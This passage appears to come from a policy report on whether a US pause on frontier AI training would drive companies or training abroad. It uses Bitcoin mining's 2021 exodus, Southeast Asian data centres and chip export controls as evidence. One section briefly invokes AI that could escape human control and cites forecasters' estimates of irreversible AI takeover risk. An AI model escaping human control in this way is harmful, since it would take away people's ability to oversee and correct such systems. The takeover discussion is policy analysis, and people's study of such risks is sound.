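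The home government would also keep much of its power over a company that moved. Redwood notes that the government could press chip makers to cut the company off, since they depend on American equipment and software. Executives who broke export law could not safely come home. Asbestos companies escaped legal reach only after local owners with no property in America or Europe took over the factories. An AI company that left in a hurry would still have shareholders, data centres and bank accounts in the United States, though a new foreign company that hired its former staff would have far fewer of these ties.

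### When moving would pay

Even a company that could move would have to decide whether it was worth it. Let $g$ be what it gains each month by training freely abroad instead of obeying the pause at home, $T$ the length of the pause in months, $m$ the number of months the move takes, and $C$ the cost of moving. The company benefits only from the part of the pause that is left after the move, so moving pays only if

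$$g \times (T - m) > C$$

Suppose the gain is $2 billion a month, the move takes a year and the cost is $20 billion. These are invented figures.

| | 90-day wait | Five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Months left after the move | 0 | 48 |
| Total gain | $0 | $96 billion |
| Cost of moving | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Does moving pay? | No | Yes |

The 90-day wait would end nine months before the company finished moving. The company would break even on the move only if the wait lasted 22 months, because moving would take 12 months and earning back the cost would take another ten.

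Governments can increase how long a pause must last before moving becomes profitable. If a product rule closed the home market and halved the gain from moving, the pause would have to last 32 months. If export controls stretched the move to three years and tripled its cost, the company would lose money by leaving even under a five-year pause, spending $60 billion to gain $48 billion.

Doubt about how long a pause will last also discourages moving. Suppose the company thinks the halt has a one-in-five chance of lasting five years and will otherwise end within a year. The expected gain in the original example is then $19.2 billion, just less than the cost.

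Amodei's wait would start again with each much stronger model, so a company that left would escape all the later waits too. But a company that stayed could still sell the new model and do research with older ones during each wait. If waiting cost a company $200 million a month and it spent half its time waiting, it would need more than 16 years abroad to recover $20 billion. It seems very unlikely that any company would leave for that reason.

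A longer pause could also be designed to give companies less reason to leave. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports slowing down, suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. They could not train new models but would still earn money from existing ones, so they would gain less by leaving.

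Warning companies well in advance makes it easier for them to leave. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the whole move takes in the example. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt dangerous work almost at once, but companies could use the delay to put their next data centres abroad.

### What companies did after threatening to leave

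In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then being drafted. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The act passed, and OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU.

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and the leading companies stayed. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. That October the state's attorney general let the restructuring proceed on terms that included a promise from OpenAI to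 remain in California.

In two of these cases the state did not do what the company objected to, so nobody found out whether the company would have left. Some technology companies do carry out such threats. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas after objecting to a state law on schools. But neither company lost its American customers, investors or suppliers by moving to Texas, so the moves are weak evidence about whether a company would move to another country.

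The threats may still have influenced the law, so legislators have good reason to work out whether a company could really leave. Redwood argues that if leaving is practically impossible, companies can't use it as leverage. Leahy and Alfour cite a New Yorker report that in OpenAI's early days Greg Brockman, now its president, suggested it could play world powers off against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. OpenAI never did this.

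Companies have more often withheld a product from a market than moved their work elsewhere. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. Europeans did not get the models, but Meta kept developing them outside the EU, as it had before.

Data-centre builders are quicker to go elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many companies built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. This matches the finding from carbon pricing that new investment moves more readily than existing plants. It suggests that the pause on construction in Slotkin's proposal would displace more activity than the pause on developing models.

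But a construction ban would also give companies less reason to move their research, since they could keep training in the data centres they have. Leahy and Alfour point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Savings like that could let companies train much better models in their existing data centres for some time.

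### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

Even if every American company stayed and obeyed the pause, Chinese developers could still continue, and restrictions on departing companies would not affect them. This is a much stronger objection to a national pause than the risk that companies would relocate.

A similar problem already stops companies from pausing alone. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's researchers concluded that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer, and that a pause should be collective and verified. A national law would solve this problem among American companies by requiring them all to stop, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

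How much time a pause could provide depends on how far ahead American companies are. According to Parekh, Amodei says their lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasons that much Chinese progress comes from using American algorithms and from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

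That would be negative leakage, since a rule in America would slow development in China as well. The effect would not last, because distillation helps a developer reach the frontier but not pass it. Once Chinese models had caught up, the speed of further progress would depend heavily on how many advanced chips their developers could get.

The one-year figure is an untested judgement by forecasters who favour pacing, but their case doesn't depend on it alone. They propose that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, and they hope that China might also slow down for its own safety. They also argue that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so China could steal the results of racing ahead. A pause spent on better security might even lengthen the American lead.

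Much depends on whether a government would notice in time that its lead was disappearing and could restart quickly. Companies would still have their chips and staff, so restarting would be easier than reopening a flooded mine. But Chinese laboratories might keep their best models secret, and American estimates of the gap could then be several months out of date. Leahy and Alfour would avoid this risk through an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

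### Why delay is a better measure than leakage

A leakage rate works well for asbestos because the harm adds up. Each tonne that nobody uses spares some people from disease.

Some of the harms people fear from AI don't add up like this. They would begin when anyone, anywhere, first built a system capable of them, such as one that could escape human control for good. Suppose a pause stops 100 large training runs at home and causes 20 more abroad. The leakage rate is only 20%, but if one of those 20 runs produces the dangerous system when an American company would have, the pause has prevented none of these harms. The rate could also be 100%, and the pause would still delay the system by two years if foreign developers were that far behind.

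For harms of this kind, it is more useful to ask how much later the first dangerous system arrives because of the pause. Suppose that without a pause an American company would build one in 12 months and a Chinese company in 20. With a pause, the Chinese company has less to copy and needs 26 months. An American company that moves abroad spends a year moving and then needs the same 12 months of work, so it gets there in 24. The pause therefore delays the first arrival from month 12 to month 24:

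$$\text{delay} = \min(24, 26) - \min(12, 20) = 12 \text{ months}$$

If no American company moved, the delay would be 14 months, so relocation shortens it by only two months in this example. If moving took 15 months instead of 12, the relocated company would fall behind the Chinese one and would not shorten the delay. Stopping companies from leaving therefore helps most when foreign rivals are far behind and achieves little when they are close.

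Delay is also a fairer measure for comparing short waits with long halts. Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six of 90 days would add up to about 18 months. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could do other work while waiting, and shorter still if Chinese developers reached that level first. A single short pause may cause no delay. In 2023, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month halt, but Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that most people thought the companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway.

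Extra months are valuable only if someone uses them well. To illustrate the stakes, AI Futures Project supposes that the risk of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if development continues at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules that still keep the United States ahead of China. The reduction would be much smaller if the extra time produced little useful safety research.

The leakage rate is still the right measure for harms that grow with use, such as fraud or routine cybercrime, where doubling the number of misused systems roughly doubles the damage. The length of a delay also doesn't show who would build the system first. If that were a less careful developer, or a government that wanted to use the system against its own citizens or its neighbours, some people would reasonably prefer that an American company had built it a year earlier. This is the core of Amodei's objection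 to a pause, and preventing American companies from moving abroad would not address it.

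## How computing has moved across borders: Bitcoin mining and foreign data centres

Large-scale computing has moved abroad after government restrictions in at least two cases. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and within months much of the mining was taking place in the United States and Kazakhstan. More recently, American limits on chip sales to China have led Chinese AI developers to train models in Southeast Asian data centres.

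### China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose records are kept by a worldwide network of computers. About every ten minutes, the network pays newly issued bitcoins to whichever miner first solves a puzzle that computers can solve only by guessing. Miners use specialised machines that do nothing but guess. The usual measure of mining power is the number of guesses per second, called the *hashrate*.

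On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining, which the cabinet had never targeted before, according to South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Energy was one of the main reasons. Fortune (2021) reported that rising demand for coal had led some producers to reopen idle mines without permission, and that fatal accidents had increased. Some remote regions had nevertheless welcomed Bitcoin miners for the revenue they brought in.

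Many miners had switched off by the end of June. The detailed national notice came only on 24 September, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It prohibited new mining projects, forbade power companies to supply miners, and required officials to treat mining as an industry "to be eliminated". It also made the ban on new projects count in the government's assessments of officials' energy saving, which gave those in regions that benefited from mining revenue a reason to comply.

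This process rule was unusually easy to avoid by moving abroad. A factory that relocates may lose customers or pay more for shipping, but the Bitcoin network pays a miner the same amount in Texas as in Sichuan.

### Where the mining went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of world mining power until January 2022. The last column below comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service that uses a different method, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

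| Share of world mining power | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The ban can therefore explain only the later fall from 46%. Between April 2021 and January 2022, China lost about 25 points, while the United States gained 21 and Kazakhstan gained five.

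The worldwide hashrate dropped 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). It reached its low on 27 June, at 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By 21 December, about six months later, it was at 194, almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record of 248 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022).

Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, explain why we should expect Bitcoin mining worldwide to recover fully after a national ban. The network pays out a fixed number of bitcoins however many people are mining. Suppose ten equal miners share $1,000 a day, so each earns $100. If a ban shuts down four of them, the other six earn about $167 each. The higher earnings attract new miners until there are ten again, each earning $100. New miners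 can use the idle machines from the country that banned mining, so they don't have to wait for more to be made.

If the ban had no lasting effect on the world total, its leakage rate was about 100%, far higher than any rate in the asbestos or tobacco figures. The true rate is uncertain because other things also affected mining. American mining power had grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021 and would probably have kept growing. Bitcoin's price rose that autumn, which draws in miners with or without a ban. Without the ban, the network might also have grown well past its old level by December, in which case some of the loss had not yet been made up.

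The move may even have increased the harm. The Cambridge researchers cite a study which found that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Ibañez and colleagues describe a less definite earlier forecast, in which world emissions from mining would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing activity, or rise by 4.4% if they went wherever moving was most profitable.

### Mining that stayed in China

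In the table, reported mining power in China is zero in July and August 2021 and 30 exahashes in September, more than a fifth of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that much secret capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners had carried on in hiding, using software that made their machines appear to be in other countries, and later became confident enough to disguise their location less thoroughly.

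The estimates depend on where miners appear to be when they connect to a *mining pool*, a group that combines its members' guesses and shares the winnings. Only a few pools supplied data, and they accounted for 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In August 2021, more than 9% of world mining appeared to be in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining.

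*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) argues that large-scale hiding was unlikely, because the fall in China's reported share matched the fall in the worldwide total. The worldwide total is hard to fake, so this is good evidence that most Chinese machines shut down in June. It is much weaker evidence about July and August, when the total was rising again. Rauchs took that rise as a sign that miners had redeployed Chinese machines overseas, but some of the machines may have restarted in China.

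The August figures for other countries are therefore probably too high. They add up to 100%, but if a fifth of the world's mining was still in China, they should add up to only 80%.

Bitcoin mining has never disappeared from China, despite five years of prohibition. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) put the country's share at 14% and attributed the revival to cheap electricity and surplus data centres in provinces such as Xinjiang. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the latest estimate as 12.2%, or about 115 exahashes, compared with about 149 for the entire world in January 2021. Energy use has grown far less than the hashrate because newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity.

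### How Kazakhstan ran short of power

Kazakhstan had cheap coal-fired electricity, a border with China and an existing mining industry. Estecahandy spent three months there interviewing miners and officials for *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). A sales manager at Enegix, one of the largest mining companies, described getting dozens of calls a day after the announcement from people in China looking for somewhere to plug in their machines. Enegix had just created a 180-megawatt mining site, the most powerful in the country.

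Trucks carried Bitcoin-mining machines from China to Kazakhstan. Some Chinese owners relocated their operations, keeping their machines and paying a Kazakh company to house them. Others sold their machines to dealers, who quickly found local buyers, so new owners replaced the Chinese ones. One woman who ran a few small sites recalled investors who knew nothing about the business offering millions of dollars. At a party in Almaty, a student found two rooms of a three-bedroom flat full of running machines.

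Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity. National consumption usually grew by 1% or 2% a year, but in 2021 it grew by 8%. That autumn the grid operator began rationing, and Enegix lost power for four to six hours a day at peak times, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021). On 25 January 2022 a blackout left southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan without power for about twelve hours. Mining contributed by adding a large load to a network that was already weak, since many of its power stations and lines dated from Soviet times.

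The government then began shutting down mining sites, and by mid-March 2022 it had announced 106 closures, 51 of them by force. A law that took effect in April 2023 required miners to hold licences and let them buy power from the national grid only when there was a surplus, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan's President Signs Legislation to Limit Energy Usage of Crypto Mining* (2023). Miners could still import electricity, generate their own or use renewable sources. Kazakhstan's share of world mining fell from 18% in October 2021 to 4% in May 2023, according to Mellerud's *Bitcoin Mining Around the World*. It has since dropped below 2%.

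Mexico took six years to tighten its rules on battery recyclers after the American lead limit, but Kazakhstan began closing Bitcoin mines within nine months of China's announcement, probably because a blackout is much harder to ignore than lead dust. Kazakhstan's crackdown did not reduce mining worldwide either. The Bitcoin network kept growing, and other countries with cheap power, such as Paraguay and Ethiopia, are now among the ten largest hosts.

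### Chinese AI models trained abroad

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese developers could still use these chips by renting them in other countries. The developers and their engineers stay in China, send their code and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and download the finished model.

*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks of Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power are rising"), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes the practice as a common compromise. Developers train their models abroad and run the finished models at home, because less powerful chips are enough for running them.

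Most of this was legal because American export rules mainly control the movement of physical goods. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer. According to Caijing, the customer would break the rules if it was on an American blacklist and had no licence, if it hid behind a shell company or false documents, or if it had the chips smuggled into China.

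The amount of AI training that moved is harder to establish. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the data-centre capacity that customers had contracted for rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to figures that Caijing cites. But *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times report published in Portuguese, describes American and Chinese technology giants investing billions in Malaysia. The Johor figure includes companies from both countries, along with ordinary cloud services, so it is an upper limit on Chinese AI training there and probably far above the actual amount.

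The most prominent case is Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up whose Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models on several tests. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training its models on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American controls. He also accused it of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's best model. If he is right about the chips in Thailand, foreign data centres have been used for training quite near the frontier as well as for smaller projects.

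The rules began to change soon afterwards:

- **January 2026.** The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. It would let the government regulate remote use of a chip in the same way as an export of the chip. The bill was still in the Senate in August.
- **August.** News reports revealed that the Commerce Department's export enforcers were investigating how Chinese developers got computing power through third countries. For the first time, they were looking at rentals as well as smuggling.
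- **November.** Washington moved to tighten limits on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Members of Congress were also trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill, as Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports.
- **December.** Nvidia had told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026).

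The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese developers were hurrying to secure capacity because they feared limits on remote use. Stopping new shipments does not affect chips already in Johor, so a developer that signed a contract in time may be able to keep training there for years unless Congress also restricts renting.

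A rule on renting would also have a gap, because it could not cover chips inside China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed advanced Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. The site was linked to the founder of Megaspeed, which had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

These developers went abroad because the chips were there, not because China had told them to stop training. An American company under a pause would go abroad because training was still allowed there. Even so, the developers' experience weakens part of the case that relocation is impractical, because a company that rents a foreign data centre doesn't have to move its staff or ship any chips. It needs only a contract, enough free capacity and a home country whose law doesn't prohibit remote training.

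### How AI training differs from mining

Bitcoin mining and AI training both turn electricity into computation in large sheds full of chips, but most of the practical differences between them make AI training harder to move. The 2021 exodus of Bitcoin miners is therefore an imperfect guide to whether AI training would relocate.

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Anything from a flat to hundreds of megawatts | Hundreds of megawatts, up to a gigawatt or more |
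| Links between chips | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between thousands of chips |
| Power supply | Can stop and start at any time | Needs steady power |
| Resale of hardware | Open market with many small buyers | Strong demand, but governments can block exports |
| Building time | Weeks or months if power is available | Often more than a year for the largest sites |
| Visibility | Easy to hide | Easy to see the building, hard to see who is using it |
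| Skilled staff | Few | Many specialists, who can work remotely |

*Size* matters because spare electricity tends to come in small amounts. Miners leaving China could use 5 spare megawatts in one town and 50 in another. A one-gigawatt training site would need more than two-fifths of the capacity customers had contracted for in Johor after one of the fastest data-centre booms in the world.

A developer can't easily get around this by spreading a training run over many small sites. Each mining machine guesses on its own and sends only short messages, whereas the thousands of chips in a training run each process some of the data and must combine their results before starting the next step. If a step takes ten seconds of computing and one second of exchanging results, the chips are busy 91% of the time. If slower links between distant sites stretched the exchange to ten seconds, they would be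 busy only half the time. Researchers are finding ways to exchange results less often, so this obstacle may shrink.

Interruptions in the power supply also cost AI operators more than they cost miners. A miner who loses electricity for five hours a day loses about a fifth of the day's income but no past work. A training run can restart from a saved copy, but much more expensive hardware sits idle in the meantime. Ethan Vera of Luxor, the company behind Hashrate Index, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly, which AI sites can't yet do. Luxor sells services to miners, so Vera has an interest in praising their flexibility, but ChinaTechNews' *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) also notes that AI data centres have stricter requirements for uninterrupted running.

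Mining recovered partly because any owner who gave up could resell their machines to someone in a country that still allowed mining. Used AI chips would sell just as quickly. But no government tried to stop mining machines from leaving China, whereas American export controls already cover advanced AI chips.

Bitcoin's six-month recovery is good evidence that computing hardware can move within months when other countries have spare power and space for it. It doesn't show much about how long a frontier training site would take to build, because nobody rebuilt a single huge installation. Instead, thousands of owners found room in many places, including some sites that were already finished or under construction. A very large AI site also needs a high-capacity grid connection or its own power station, heavy cooling equipment and a fast network between its chips.

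An AI developer moving abroad might shorten that wait considerably by taking over a mining site, although it would have to replace most of the equipment inside. Publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, largely because they already have land and power connections.

The two industries also differ in how easily they can hide. Chinese miners survived the ban by scattering their machines and disguising their connections. An American company could hardly hide a gigawatt data centre from its own government, so a domestic pause would be easier to enforce than the mining ban was. Satellite images can reveal a data centre abroad, but not who is using it. Kratsios made the accusation about Thailand only after Moonshot had trained a model good enough to attract attention.

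Bitcoin mining needs few skilled staff, which is why investors with no experience could enter the business in Kazakhstan. Training a frontier AI model needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together and work out why a run is going wrong. The need for such engineers would slow down a new foreign rival much more than an established American company, whose engineers could run the training abroad from their existing offices if the law let them.

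## How the concentration of chips and data centres changes the risk

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. A few companies design and manufacture those chips, a few own most of them, and most of the largest data centres are in the United States. These facts affect different outcomes, though discussions of an AI pause often treat them as a single American advantage. The small number of chipmakers mainly limits replacement, because a foreign rival can't grow faster than its supply of chips. The small number of owners mainly limits relocation, because most of them are American companies that a pause law could bind. The location of the data centres determines how quickly training could restart abroad.

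### Who makes advanced chips

Chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's processors. It prints the finest patterns on them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Each processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep it working. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are leading suppliers of this memory.

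China's best alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compares the two companies by measuring their chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would have the same theoretical computing power.

| Estimates for 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
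| Transistors per square millimetre, in millions | 224 (made by TSMC) | 113 (made by SMIC of China) |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's and depends on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

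A foreign developer hoping to replace paused American companies would therefore be short of chips unless it could buy Nvidia's. So would an American company that moved abroad, because it would need the same suppliers as before. Huawei couldn't supply it with many chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for China.

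### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29% includes other American companies and Chinese ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. If either developer wanted to leave the United States, it would have to persuade those suppliers to provide chips abroad or find a new supplier with enough to spare. The suppliers do far more business in America than any one developer brings them, so they would have little reason to help a developer avoid an American law.

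Concentrated ownership does less to prevent replacement. A Chinese developer doesn't need to own chips if it can rent them, and an American cloud company might be willing to rent them out unless the law forbids it.

### Where the data centres are

More than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's estimate that they have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of all AI computing power in use. China has three of the top 60. The other 73% is in smaller sites or sites that researchers have not mapped, so this list can't be used to work out each country's share of the total.

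American companies also build abroad, as they have in Malaysia. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and other partners. Such sites are the easiest places for American training to go because they already have the chips, electricity and cooling. A company might only have to switch some machines from serving customers to training.

A developer without a foreign site would wait much longer. Work on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, began in October 2023, and the first building started running 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That building held the equivalent of only 19,000 H100s. A company that had to build from scratch would gain little by moving abroad during a pause of less than two years.

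### How American law reaches chips made abroad

American export law covers some goods that never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out the *foreign direct product rules*, which apply when a foreign maker produces goods using certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of American technology. The seller needs an American licence if the goods also match a technical description and are going to a listed country or customer.

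Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced AI chip for a company in Malaysia, which wants to resell it to a company in China. The chip has never been in America. But the factory used American equipment, so the Malaysian company needs an American licence for the sale.

The US government used this power against Huawei in 2020, when it extended the controls to any company that used American technology, software or equipment to make Huawei's chips. In December 2024 it extended them to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, including memory that South Korean companies make in China. It also negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking machines with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

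The United States could use its export controls to keep new chips out of any country that took in American developers during a pause. So far it has mostly used them to hold back Chinese developers, which does little to stop an American company from moving its training abroad.

### How chip policy changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It exempted 18 close partners, limited how much computing power each company could install in most other countries, and largely shut out China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

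US policy on chip sales to China itself changed direction several times. In early 2025 Nvidia had to start applying for licences to sell the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. In August the government approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for the more powerful H200, this time taking 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

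Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives a figure for approved sales that is close to Huawei's whole output for the year, if most of the chips were H200s, which have about the same raw computing power as H100s. Many fewer seem to have arrived. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

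Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be just under 100,000 chips. In November the company stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The biggest tightening of the controls since President Trump returned to office came the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence.

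*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for *significant* in the regulators' unit of chip performance. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than anyone would use to train a frontier model.

The rule also covers contracts that Chinese developers hurried to sign before the change. Data centres already renting to them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier deals contestable, so the data centres may challenge them.

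Two details of the November rule would make it easier for American companies to escape a pause. First, companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licences for the five countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. An American company could therefore keep filling a Malaysian data centre with chips while its Chinese competitors could not. Second, the rule formally repealed the 2025 licensing system, including its controls on exporting the weights of advanced models. Both choices are unsurprising in a policy aimed at China, but a law that paused American training would have to reverse them.

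McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would put into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, to China. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of ASML's most advanced older-generation chipmaking machines, which Chinese factories still depend on.

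### How many chips have reached China illegally

No reliable public count exists of the chips that companies have diverted to China in breach of the controls. McGuire thought the most important purpose of Congress's hearings in early December 2026 was to find that number, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not provide it. Epoch's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips.

*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, puts the value of the diverted chips at $10 billion but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. If it is right, and all the money went on Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, Epoch's rough price, it would have bought 250,000 chips with the computing power of about 625,000 H100s. The total computing power is probably lower, because some of the money would have paid for the rest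 of the server, and older chips give less computing power for the price.

Even the higher number is less than 3% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. But it is about 70% of what Huawei will produce, so smuggling that barely affects the American total could still make a large difference to Chinese developers.

### How long a training run would take at Horinger

The effect of having fewer chips can be seen in the size of individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s in late 2026. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

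Suppose a company uses all of Colossus 2 for 90 days to train a model. If both sites used their chips equally efficiently, the same work at Horinger would take

$$\frac{90\ \text{days}}{0.07} \approx 1{,}290\ \text{days}$$

or about three and a half years. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the run could take anywhere from two to nearly eight years. Equal efficiency is also a generous assumption, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves chips idle more often.

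Better training methods shorten this time. Leahy and Alfour's figures for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, imply that the cost of training an equivalent model has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that saving came from cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a site whose chips stay the same. If hardware and methods contributed equal factors, better methods alone would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year. GPT-2 was also tiny by current standards, so frontier training may improve at a different rate.

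| When the run starts at Horinger | Length if methods improve 2.5 times a year | Length if they improve 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,290 days | 1,290 days |
| In one year | 510 days | 800 days |
| In two years | 210 days | 500 days |
| In three years | 80 days | 310 days |

At the faster rate of improvement, a developer at Horinger would finish sooner by waiting a year to start. If it began now with today's methods, it would finish in 1,290 days, but if it waited a year, it would finish 875 days from now. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would also cut the run to about 720 days with today's methods and about 240 with the faster improvement.

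Colossus 2 could use the better methods too, so it would stay 14 times as fast as today's Horinger. But better methods would shorten the time a small site needs to match a model that someone else has already trained. That time matters most for a pause, because the paused companies' best model stays the same while others catch up. Methods would probably improve more slowly if the leading American companies stopped training, so the faster column may understate how long a pause could last.

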